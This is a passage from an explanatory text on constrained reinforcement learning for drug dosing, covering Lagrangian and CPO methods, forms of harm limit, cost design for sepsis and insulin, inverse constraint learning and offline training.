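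Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to stay within the limit throughout training instead of only at the end. It calculates a new multiplier for each update:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ and estimate its total cost.
2. For each action, estimate its advantage, which is how much more reward or cost it leads to than the policy's usual behavior.
3. Find the small change in policy that adds the most reward without pushing the predicted cost over the limit.
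4. If no small change can meet the limit, ignore the reward and reduce the cost.
5. Check the new policy against the data, and shrink the change if its estimated cost is too high.

Step 3 solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[A_r(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[A_c(s,a)]}{1-\gamma}\le d,\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the advantages for reward and cost, and $\bar D_{KL}$ measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's. The prediction relies on the states the old policy reached, so it can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's cost is at most

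$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For hourly dosing, this guarantee can be too weak to be useful. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows a total cost 140 above the limit. If each hour of low blood pressure costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, even for a patient whose pressure is always low.

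CPO did much better in experiments than you would expect from this guarantee. It kept simulated robots close to their limits, while an ordinary Lagrangian method often went over or became too cautious. When the penalty had a fixed weight, the results were very sensitive to the weight chosen. In one task, a weight of 1 led to huge costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. But Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. Newer methods still build on CPO, including *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

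### Keeping the multiplier from overshooting

In the infusion example, λ took 14 rounds to climb from 1.25 to 3.35, and 8% of patients had low blood pressure in each round. A larger step size would speed this up but could make λ overshoot. With η ten times as large, λ would jump from 0 to 12.5 in the first round, and training would then result in the low rate for seven rounds before λ came back down.

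Stooke and colleagues explain this as a problem of control engineering. The ordinary update makes λ a running total of past violations, so λ keeps rising until the cost has dropped below the limit, by which time it may be far too high. They replaced it with PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, a standard way to hold a machine at a set value:

$$\lambda=\max\bigl(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\bigr)$$

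Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running total of past excesses, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost. The first term makes λ respond immediately, and the last term raises λ when the cost is climbing, even before the cost reaches the limit. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero produces the ordinary method.

On four simulated robot tasks, adding the proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of settings. Updating the running total faster also stopped the oscillations in cost, but λ then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

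The right λ also depends on the scale of the reward. If designers score time in target from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, λ must be 100 times larger. The researchers corrected for this by balancing the influence of reward and cost on each update. Training was then nearly identical when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use a more elaborate controller called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It first replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If the cost starts at $x_0$ and is not yet changing, the target after $t$ updates is

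$$d+(x_0-d)(1+c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}$$

where $c_r$ sets the speed. With a starting cost of 30%, a limit of 5% and $c_r$ = 0.1, the target is about 23% after 10 updates and 6% after 50. The controller also estimates how much the cost is changing for reasons other than λ, such as random noise or the policy's own learning, and corrects for this. PID control is a special case of the method.

The table shows the share of training that a simulated race car spent over its limit, using four different methods to train the policy:

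| Training method | Ordinary λ | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

PPO and TRPO learn only from the current policy's behavior, while DDPG and TD3 also reuse older data. ADRC barely helped DDPG and TD3 on this task, although it cut TD3's violations from 81% to 41% on another. Even the best result in the table was over the limit for a third of training. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but the final policy matters more. In a separate swimming task, final policies trained with PPO exceeded the limit 28% of the time with PID and 14% with ADRC. For TRPO, the rates were 38% and 12%.

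Better control of λ helps when λ responds too slowly or too strongly. But if the best policy is a mix of rates and training always picks a single rate, training still has to keep switching between rates to achieve the average.

### Which patients does an average limit protect?

A limit on average harm can leave some patients with a risk well above it. Suppose half the hospital's patients are frail and the policy cannot tell which ones. Under a 5% limit, the best policy gives the medium rate to two patients in nine. Overall, 5% of patients have low blood pressure, but this includes 6.7% of frail patients and 3.3% of the others.

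An average also hides how harm is spread among individuals. Suppose policy X causes one hour of low blood pressure in every patient, while policy Y causes 20 hours in 5% of patients and none in the rest. Both average one hour per patient, but other kinds of limit can distinguish them:

| Kind of limit | Example | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | At most 1 hour per patient on average | Meets it | Meets it |
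| Chance | At most 1% of patients have more than 4 hours | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Tail risk | The worst-affected 5% average at most 4 hours | Meets it | Breaks it |
| Per-step | No patient has low pressure in any hour | Breaks it | Breaks it |

A chance limit counts how many patients pass a threshold but not by how much, so 5 hours and 50 hours count the same. A tail-risk limit also counts severity. *TRC* (2023) builds one into a method similar to CPO, using conditional value at risk, which is the average cost among the worst cases. But there are few such cases to learn from, since the worst 1% of 1,000 patients is ten people. Per-step limits are the strictest and may be impossible to meet, because some patients' blood pressure will drop whatever dose they get. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) therefore aims to meet them with high probability instead of certainty.

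*Saute RL* (2022) compared several methods on a simulated car that had to avoid hazards. Its own method tells the policy how much of its safety budget remains, and aims to keep nearly every run within that budget. These are the costs during training:

| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of runs | Cost exceeded in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO (average limit) | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
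| Lagrangian (average limit) | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian (average limit) | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with a tail-risk limit | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Saute | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The methods that limited average cost lowered it somewhat but barely improved the worst runs, and the PID version's worst runs had the highest costs of any method. The car's performance on its task differed little between methods. Avoiding the worst harms could mean giving up much more benefit in patients, because the drug often causes both the benefit and the harm.

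### Insulin with two kinds of limit

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes* (Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues, 2026) compared an average limit with a per-step one on ten simulated adults. The Lagrangian policy had limits of 5% on time with glucose below 90 mg/dL and 20% on time above 140 mg/dL. It also had a limit on insulin still active in the body.

The other policy used a barrier-Lyapunov method. Its barrier is a rule about how quickly glucose may approach a boundary:

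$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_t),\qquad h(s)=\text{glucose}-90$$

In this formula, η is the largest share of the remaining distance to the lower limit of 90 that glucose may fall in one step. If η were 0.2, a patient at 110 could fall no lower than 106 in the next step, and one at 95 no lower than 94. A second barrier limits rises toward 140 in the same way. The Lyapunov part pushes glucose closer to 120 over time. Training penalizes violations predicted by a simple model of the patient's response, so it doesn't guarantee that glucose will stay within these rules.

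| Controller | Time at 90–140 mg/dL | Time below 90 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Yale protocol (written rules) | 27.5% | 12.4% |
| Learned, no limits | 42.7% | 15.6% |
| Learned, Lagrangian | 39.0% | 7.5% |
| Learned, barrier-Lyapunov | 40.1% | 3.6% |

The Lagrangian policy halved the time below 90 compared with the unconstrained policy and reduced time in range by less than 4 percentage points, but time below 90 still exceeded the 5% limit. The one patient with detailed results spent 4.3% of the time below 90, within the limit, but 45% above 140, more than twice the share allowed.

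The limits may have been impossible to meet. Together they require the patient to spend at least 75% of the time between 90 and 140, and the best controller reached only 55% for that patient. If no policy can meet a limit, λ rises to the maximum the designers set and then acts as a large fixed penalty. Training also lasted only 100 simulated three-day episodes, so λ may not have had time to settle.

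The barrier-Lyapunov policy did better on low glucose, and its results varied much less between patients. This is some evidence for per-step limits. However, the two policies also used different learning algorithms, and only the barrier method used a model to predict the next glucose reading, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from the kind of limit.

### Could a single reward do the same job?

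The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of a single reward. If so, designers would never strictly need a separate cost. In a related 2021 paper, *Reward is Enough*, Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a general method for maximizing it would also solve the special cases.

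Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a single reward is the special case, since a method that handles several rewards can also handle one. They add that a program that learns each objective separately can adapt faster when priorities change. For example, if a hospital lowered its limit from 5% to 3%, a program with a separate critic for harm could reuse what it had learned about blood pressure.

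The mathematical case against the hypothesis is strong when harm has a limit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as an objective built from several rewards only if that objective is equivalent to a fixed weighting of those rewards. An objective with a limit meets this condition only in trivial cases, such as when every policy stays within the limit.

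In the infusion example, suppose the hospital gradually moves patients from the low rate to the medium rate. Under the 5% limit, the policy improves until half have moved, and moving any more makes it unacceptable. A weighted score changes by the same amount with each patient who moves, so it can't rise to the halfway point and then fall.

A weighted score can also miss good doses. If the medium rate achieved only 65% time in target, it would beat the low rate only when λ was below 0.83 and the high rate only when λ was above 1.14, so no weight would select it. A mix of the low and high rates could match the medium rate's 8% risk of low blood pressure and average 66% time in target. But that mix would expose about a fifth of patients to a 30% risk of low blood pressure, and many clinicians would prefer to give everyone the medium rate. A limit on average risk would not select the medium rate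 either, so protecting those patients would require a limit on each patient's risk.

Defenders of a single reward can answer that limits lead to strange preferences. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that the reward hypothesis holds exactly when preferences satisfy five axioms, and showed that CMDPs can violate two of them. One is independence, which requires that if A is better than B, A remains better after each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Under the 5% limit, giving everyone the low rate is better than giving everyone the medium rate. Mixing each half and half with the low rate reverses the order, because the low-medium mix meets the limit and achieves more time in target than the low rate alone.

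The other is continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in preference. A 5% limit on low blood pressure creates such a jump, because a policy with 5.1% low blood pressure ranks below one with 5%, however much better its sedation is.

A limit on average harm can make the right dose for one patient depend on the risks that other patients face, and nothing about a patient's body changes suddenly at a 5% limit. But hospitals often have reasons to set firm limits, and some people reject the idea that any amount of time in the target range could make up for a death. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward cannot express goals like these, which people refuse to measure on a common scale.

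*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) confirms that no fixed reward can express a class of problems that includes CMDPs. But an agent can solve these problems if its reward changes during training. The Lagrangian method does this by training on a single reward, $r-\lambda c$, in each round and then changing λ.

One reward is also enough in a weaker sense. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that always gives the same dose in the same state is optimal under some reward, such as one that is 1 when the policy's dose is chosen and 0 otherwise. But designers could write that reward only if they already knew the right dose for every patient. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the blogger and researcher Csaba Szepesvári suggests that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with several objectives. Clinicians can say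 that low blood pressure should affect at most 5% of patients without knowing that this limit corresponds to a weight of 3.33 in one group and 1.67 in another.

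## How is harm turned into a cost, and who sets the limit?

In the infusion example, a patient with low blood pressure counted as 1 and any other patient as 0. Most harms are harder to score because designers have to decide how much worse a severe case is than a mild one. They also have to decide how much harm to allow in total. Both decisions are partly value judgments, and a formula can hide them.

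### Thresholds and severity

The simplest cost counts the hours a measurement spends on the wrong side of a threshold. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025), which describes a system for treating sepsis, the thresholds are an oxygen saturation of 92% and a urine output of 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour, or 35 mL an hour for a 70 kg patient. Clinicians already use numbers like these, so they can easily check such a cost. But if each hour past the threshold adds 1, an hour at a saturation of 91% adds as much as an hour at 70%, and training doesn't penalize the policy for letting a patient just below the threshold get much worse. A patient who arrives with a saturation of 88% also adds to the cost before the policy has given any dose, and enough such patients can use up the whole limit.

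A graded cost rises with severity. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one for simulated patients with diabetes. Leaving out a scaling factor and some terms for how fast glucose is changing, the cost of a reading $G$ in mg/dL is

$$c(G)=3\,\frac{(70-G)^+}{20}+10\left(\frac{(54-G)^+}{20}\right)^2+\frac{(G-180)^+}{50}+4\left(\frac{(G-250)^+}{50}\right)^2$$

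where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A reading of 65 costs 0.75 and a reading of 30 costs 20.4. In the insulin reward of Desman and colleagues, both scored −1.

### The glucose risk index

Diabetes researchers have a standard formula for the danger of a glucose reading:

$$r(G)=10\,f(G)^2,\qquad f(G)=1.509\left[(\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\right]$$

It corrects for the lopsided scale of glucose. As *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose* points out, a high reading of 300 is four times as far from a target of 100 as a low reading of 50. The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale, and squaring makes both directions count as risk. According to *Diabetes Technology*, the risk is zero at 112.5 mg/dL. Here is the calculation for two readings that are each 62.5 away from that point:

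| | Low reading | High reading |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | 50 | 175 |
| $\ln G$ | 3.912 | 5.165 |
| $(\ln G)^{1.084}$ | 4.387 | 5.929 |
| $f(G)$ | −1.50 | 0.83 |
| $r(G)$ | 22.5 | 6.8 |

The low reading scores more than three times as much. Glucose would have to rise to about 250 to score as badly as 50.

Other formulas strike a different balance. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* compares the standard index with a variant called the Magni risk function, which several insulin studies use as a reward.

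| Formula | Score at 50 | Score at 250 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard risk index | 22.5 | 22.4 | 1.0 |
| Cost used by Kwon and colleagues | 3.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Magni risk function | 56.3 | 17.6 | 3.2 |

To avoid an hour at a blood glucose of 50 mg/dL, a policy trained on the Magni function would accept about three times as much time at 250 mg/dL as a policy trained on the standard index would. Kwon and colleagues train their policies on the standard index but evaluate them with the Magni function. Measurement can't settle which trade-off is right, because that depends on how people weigh the immediate risk of a coma against damage that builds up over years.

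The standard index also reflects the needs of people with diabetes. It gives readings of 70 and 180 nearly the same risk. Desman and colleagues, who dosed insulin after heart surgery, gave 180 their highest score and 70 their lowest. A hospital that used the index as a cost for those patients would penalize readings that its own reward scores highest.

### Costs on doses

Designers can put a cost on the treatment itself, which the records usually show more reliably than its effects. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, wrote a cost for sepsis that adds 1 if a patient gets more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours, and another 1 if the dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) exceeds 1 microgram per kilogram per minute. They also had GPT-4 write a cost, which added a third term for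 sudden increases in vasopressors. As printed, that term ignores sudden decreases, although an abrupt stop can also make blood pressure swing dangerously.

With the hand-written cost, the trained policy gave almost no vasopressor. Its highest dose was 0.0011, while typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2. The formula assigns no cost to doses up to 1, so it cannot explain this by itself. One possible reason is that the training method imitates recorded stays with low total cost, and many of those patients probably needed little or no vasopressor. The cost did not count the harm of too little treatment, so the policy could stay within its limit while leaving patients in shock without the drug.

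Dose thresholds based on hospital records can also be confounded. Fang and colleagues cite a death rate of 90% among patients on more than 1 microgram per kilogram per minute. Doctors give doses this high to patients who are already close to death, so the figure does not show how many of them the dose harmed.

### Rare and late harms

Rare harms are hard to limit because their rate is hard to estimate precisely from training data. Severe low glucose affected 0.5% of patients in the NICE-SUGAR group with the looser glucose target. A policy with the same rate would cause about five cases in 1,000 patients, but the count could range from one to nine by chance. Designers can instead assign the cost to a more common warning sign, such as any reading below 70 mg/dL. This works only if preventing the warning sign also prevents the severe cases.

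A cost for death can be 1 if the patient dies within 30 days and 0 otherwise. A separate limit on deaths rules out the trade that policy B's reward allowed, but it does not make it easier to learn from deaths.

Death can also distort other costs. A cost that counts hours of low blood pressure, for example, may fall when patients die early, because no hours are counted after death. Kwon and colleagues deal with a similar problem in their simulator, where a run ends if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600. They add a penalty for each remaining step so that ending early is never an advantage. A hospital could treat each death as if the harm had continued for the rest of a fixed period, such as 30 days.

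### One combined cost or several limits?

When a cost adds several harms together, a policy can offset more of one harm with less of another. In the cost used by Kwon and colleagues, a glucose reading of 40 has a cost of 9.4 and a reading of 230 has a cost of 1. A policy could therefore lower its total by replacing ten readings of 230 with nine normal readings and one of 40. With a reading every five minutes, this trades 50 minutes of moderately high glucose for five minutes of dangerously low glucose.

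Separate limits prevent such trades, but it may be impossible to meet them all. In sepsis, giving fluid can raise urine output, but too much can collect in the lungs and lower the oxygen level. Suppose a hospital is choosing among three fluid regimens (the figures are invented):

| Fluid | Hours with low urine output | Hours with low oxygen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 30% | 5% | 35% |
| Moderate | 18% | 12% | 30% |
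| Generous | 8% | 25% | 33% |

A combined limit of 35% permits all three regimens, although generous fluid causes five times as much low oxygen as little fluid. Separate limits of 20% for urine and 15% for oxygen permit only the moderate regimen. If both limits are 10%, no regimen or mix of regimens meets them, because the two percentages always add up to at least 30%.

When no policy can meet every limit, which limit the trained policy violates depends on the maximum values designers set for the Lagrange multipliers, and they may have chosen those values only to keep training stable. It would be better to decide beforehand which limits take priority, for example by meeting the oxygen limit first and then getting as close as possible to the urine limit.

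### Where does the limit come from?

Guidelines are an obvious source for the limit, but they more often specify which readings are dangerous than how often a dangerous reading is acceptable. Glucose is a partial exception because the low blood glucose index has published risk bands. The index averages $r(G)$ over all readings, counting those of 112.5 or more as zero. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* gives the bands as minimal risk up to 1.1, low risk up to 2.5, moderate risk up to 5, and high risk above that. A designer could take 2.5 as the limit, adopting the judgement of the researchers who set the bands. But the index is an average, and *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* notes that many mild episodes can produce the same value as a few serious ones. For example, a patient would reach 2.5 with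 32% of readings at 70 or with 4% at 30.

A second option is to set the limit at the rate of harm under current care. In the trials pooled by Liu, Zuo and colleagues, 15% of patients lightly sedated with propofol had drug-related low blood pressure, so a limit of 15% would require a policy to do no worse than those doctors. This is a natural minimum standard, but it also allows a policy to cause any harm that resulted from those doctors' mistakes. In the Bronx study, many patients received deep sedation without an order for it, and a limit based on that rate would allow a policy to do the same just as often. The rate also depends on how sick the patients are and how often staff take readings. A hospital that checks blood pressure every five minutes will record more episodes than one that checks hourly, even if its patients do equally well.

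The third option is to ask people how much benefit they would require for each extra point of harm. Among the three infusion rates in the earlier example, moving from low to medium adds 3.3 points of time in target for each extra point of low blood pressure, while moving from medium to high adds 0.45. People who want at least one point of benefit for each point of harm would stop at the medium rate, which implies a limit of 8%. People who want at least five would choose the low rate and a limit of 2%.

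People weigh the harms and benefits of a drug differently. A nurse who has to restrain agitated patients may value sedation more than a patient who fears delirium does. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cancer treatment, where some patients would accept severe side effects to live longer and others would rather protect their quality of life. A single limit overrides some patients' preferences, so it makes most sense for harms that nearly everyone wants to avoid.

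### Learning the cost from clinicians' records

Clinicians avoid many treatments for reasons that nobody has written down. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover those unwritten rules from records. Yu, Liu and Zhao used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward for sedation, whereas the constrained version starts with a known reward and infers which high-reward choices the clinicians must have been ruling out. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that researchers fix the reward because many combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same behavior. For example, if doctors never give a certain dose, they may think it is dangerous or just useless.

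The method starts from a model of how clinicians choose. As Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of a course of treatment τ is

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\;\mathbb{1}[\tau\ \text{is allowed}]}{Z}$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the total reward, and β measures how strongly clinicians favor courses with higher rewards. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for allowed courses and 0 for forbidden ones, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program searches for the constraint that makes the recorded treatments most probable.

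For example, suppose three courses of treatment have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and β is 1:

| Course | Reward | Probability if all are allowed | Probability if high is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 1 | 9% | 27% |
| Medium dose | 2 | 24% | 73% |
| High dose | 3 | 67% | 0% |

If 20 patients in the records all received the low or medium dose, forbidding the high dose makes each treatment three times as probable, and all 20 together about three billion times as probable. The program therefore infers that clinicians considered the high dose unacceptable.

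With many states and doses, a neural network φ replaces the indicator. It gives each dose in each state a score between 0 and 1 for how acceptable it is, and the cost is 1 − φ. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the current cost within its limit, for example with a Lagrange multiplier.
2. Compare this policy's treatments with the clinicians'. Raise the cost of what the policy does more often than they do, and lower the cost of what they do more often.

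The second step adjusts the network in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clinicians}}[\nabla\log\phi(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\nabla\log\phi(\tau)]$$

and training stops when the policy's treatments look like the clinicians'. In effect, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) puts it, the learned cost is a classifier that tells the two apart.

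A treatment may be missing from the records only by chance, so the number of records matters. The method of Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues takes a confidence level, such as 90%, and is designed to find a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. With few records, the constraint has to be very strict, and the resulting policy earns little reward. Designers can take this as a sign that they need more data.

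### The Constraint Transformer

Fang and colleagues applied this method to hospital records with a system called the Constraint Transformer. They trained it on 14,313 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, to set fluids and vasopressors every four hours. The reward was based on the SOFA score. The cost took the patient's history into account, because doctors often treat two patients with the same current readings differently.

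The paper's first policy was trained without constraints, using a method called DDPG. It recommended changes in vasopressor dose of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 21.00% of cases, compared with 2.45% for physicians. Its doses were above 0.75 in 7.44% of cases, compared with 2.27% for physicians. The two DDPG figures are hard to reconcile. A change of more than 0.75 needs a dose above 0.75 before or after it, and each such dose can be part of only two changes, so the first figure should be at most about 15%. The two may have been counted differently, but the policy was still clearly more erratic than the physicians.

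Step 2 of the training loop needs examples of unacceptable treatment, and nobody could try a bad policy on patients to produce them. Fang and colleagues trained a model to predict both the next dose and the patient's response, then used it to generate ten-step courses of treatment aimed at an unusually high reward. They labeled these courses as violations and trained the cost to be high on them and low on the real records.

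No patient or doctor confirmed that the generated courses were harmful. The cost network could also learn to detect flaws in the model that generated them. For instance, the generated values for sex and readmission were valid only 60% to 70% of the time, so the network could identify many generated patients without using their treatment data.

To evaluate the policies, they used an unusual measure:

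1. Pick equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died.
2. For each patient, calculate the difference between the policy's dose and the clinician's.
3. Rank the patients by this difference and keep the half with the smallest differences.
4. Report the percentage of that half who survived.

A policy unrelated to survival would score 50%.

| Policy | Both drugs | Vasopressors only |
|---|---|---|
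| DDPG, no cost | 51.2% | 51.5% |
| Sequence model, no cost | 58.9% | 62.5% |
| Sequence model, hand-written cost | 57.8% | 59.9% |
| Sequence model, GPT-4's cost | 56.4% | 60.2% |
| Sequence model, learned cost | 60.0% | 65.2% |

Most of the paper's headline improvement over DDPG, 7.75 of 8.85 points, comes from switching to the sequence model. The learned cost added the other 1.1 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. With three other training methods, the learned cost added between 3 and 5 points, though GPT-4's cost added even more with one of them.

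Like the agreement scores for policies A and B, this measure favors low doses because healthier patients need less treatment. The policy with the hand-written cost scored 59.9% on vasopressors even though it gave almost none. A score of 65.2% is higher, but some of it probably comes from the same bias toward low doses.

The policy with the learned cost never gave a dose above 0.75 or changed a dose by that much, and its highest dose was 0.11. Fang and colleagues say this is not overly conservative, but it is at the bottom of the typical range, and a patient in severe shock might need several times as much. They also report a root-mean-square difference of 1.13 between the policy's vasopressor doses and clinicians', compared with 0.32 for a policy that gives none. Doses between 0 and 0.11 could not differ that much from clinicians' doses, so the two results must come from different versions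 or use different units.

The policy's ranking also depended on how its return was estimated. Weighted importance sampling ranked it above nine alternatives, including random dosing, but the doubly robust estimator ranked it below all nine.

The learned cost rose with SOFA scores, lactate and the death rate, and when blood pressure left its normal range. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of medical decisions. But it could equally measure how sick patients are, and a cost that is high for every dying patient is little help in identifying which dose to avoid.

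Learning constraints without exploration remains difficult. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) notes that current methods often assume the learner can keep exploring its environment, and that even a leading offline method explores during training.

### Harm, custom and blind spots

A learned cost shows what clinicians avoid, but they may avoid a treatment because it is expensive, because the pharmacy does not stock it or because nobody at that hospital was trained to use it. The program treats avoidance for any of these reasons as a sign of harm. If it had learned from records made when doctors sedated nearly everyone deeply, it would probably have put a cost on light sedation.

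The opposite error, missing a real harm, is harder to fix. If clinicians often cause a harm without noticing, their records will contain many examples of it. A strict constraint cannot forbid anything they did, because the formula would then give those records a probability of zero. The neural network version can put some cost on a common practice, but only if the trained policy follows it even more often than clinicians do. A harm that clinicians overlook is therefore left out of the learned cost, as it would be from a cost they wrote by hand.

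Comparing clinicians with different goals can help separate custom from harm. If some doctors aim for light sedation and others mainly want to prevent agitation, a dose that both groups avoid is more likely to be dangerous than a dose that only one group avoids. The method that Shah and colleagues published in May 2026 uses this idea. It groups the records by what each clinician seems to want, learns a reward for each group, and looks for constraints that all groups share. It adds a constraint only if this makes the records sufficiently more probable.

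The method was tested on small grids in which one kind of traveler preferred grass, another preferred rocks, and neither could cross water. On average it found 96% of the forbidden squares, and 87% of the squares it marked were forbidden. The other 13% of marked squares were safe ones that no traveler had happened to visit. Separating the two kinds of traveler helped only slightly. When all travelers were treated as one kind, the method found 94% of the forbidden squares, and 86% of the squares it marked were forbidden. The number of groups must be specified in advance, and the method can learn only absolute prohibitions, not a rule such as "low blood pressure in at most 5% of patients."

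Its search considers only squares that nobody visited, so it cannot find a harm that every group causes. Clinicians can help with the first error by reviewing a learned cost and removing rules that reflect only custom or supply. Addressing the second error requires comparing outcomes among patients who got different treatments.

### Letting patients state their goals

Patients can also say what they want directly. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) describes PAINT, a method for people with type 1 diabetes. The patient looks at a chart of their past glucose and insulin and draws a line beneath it, high where control was going well and low where it was not. A neural network trained to predict this line then scores the rest of the patient's records.

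PAINT limits the influence of these preferences by first training a safe policy on the Magni risk function alone. It then trains the patient's own policy to maximize

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\bigl(\pi(s)-\pi_{\text{safe}}(s)\bigr)^2$$

where $Q$ is the estimated return under the patient's reward and the second term penalizes doses that differ from the safe policy's. The patient adjusts λ with a slider. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this λ does not respond to how much harm occurs, and PAINT sets no limit on harm. At a high enough setting, the patient's preferences can outweigh the safety term. The restriction also applies to one dose at a time, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that small departures of this kind can add up.

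In the tests, written rules rather than real patients produced the labels for three virtual patients, with goals such as more time in range or fewer lows. Emerson and colleagues report that PAINT lowered glucose risk by 15% compared with a standard controller. It did best when the labels rewarded good glucose levels and worse when they rewarded particular doses or more complicated patterns. This suggests it would be sensible for patients to describe the results they want and leave the doses to the program.

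Reversing 80% of the labels made little difference. That is reassuring if patients make mistakes, but the controller may also be slow to adapt to a patient's unusual wishes.

In another test, the labels rewarded extra insulin in the two hours before regular meals. Time in range after meals rose from 33.2% to 44.2%, but the policy gave the extra insulin after meals instead of before. The controller that produced the training records had varied its doses only half as much before meals as after, so the records contained little evidence about the effect of a larger dose before meals.

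## Can a harm limit be kept when the policy learns only from past records?

Offline training can enforce a limit only on the harm it estimates, and estimates from past records are worst for the doses clinicians avoided. In a simulator, training can run the policy, measure harm above the limit, and raise the Lagrange multiplier in response. Offline training never runs the policy, so if the estimated harm is below the limit, the multiplier falls even when the real harm is above it.

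### Why rare doses can look safe

Suppose the records contain 20 unusual dosing patterns, each tried on ten patients, and every pattern causes low blood pressure in 20% of patients. Each pattern has an 11% chance of showing no cases among its ten patients, so there is a 90% chance that at least one of the 20 looks harmless. Under a limit of 5%, training rejects the patterns with recorded cases and keeps any without, but the next patients to receive those will still have a 20% risk.

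A neural network rates doses that nobody gave by extrapolating from other doses. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains why the resulting errors last. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program that overrates an action tries it, gets a worse result than predicted, and corrects the estimate. In offline training, the program can't try the action, so the error remains and spreads to its estimates for earlier decisions. A cost critic learns in the same way, so if it wrongly rates a 10:00 dose as harmless, it will also rate the 9:00 doses that lead to that dose as safer than they are.

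A method that learns only from past records must raise the estimated harm of unfamiliar doses as well as lower their estimated reward. If it lowered both estimates, untested doses would look safe.

### Staying close to clinicians and limiting harm

Researchers use "constraint" to mean two things. A behaviour constraint keeps a policy's doses close to those in the records, where the estimates are more reliable. A harm constraint limits a bad effect, such as hours of low blood pressure. A policy can satisfy either one and violate the other.

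Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a common way to keep a policy near familiar doses. *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* (2023) recommends it over the methods that most treatment studies had used, which perform poorly without new data. CQL adds a penalty to the training of the critic $Q$, which estimates the return from giving dose $a$ in state $s$:

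$$\alpha\left(\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{records}}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

The first term is close to the highest estimate for any dose, and the second is the average estimate for the doses clinicians gave. If the estimates for a low, medium and high dose are 1, 2 and 5, and clinicians gave only the first two, equally often, the penalty is 5.07 − 1.5, or 3.57 (with α at 1). Lowering the estimate for the high dose to 1 reduces the penalty to 1.05. The calculation is the same whether or not the high dose is dangerous.

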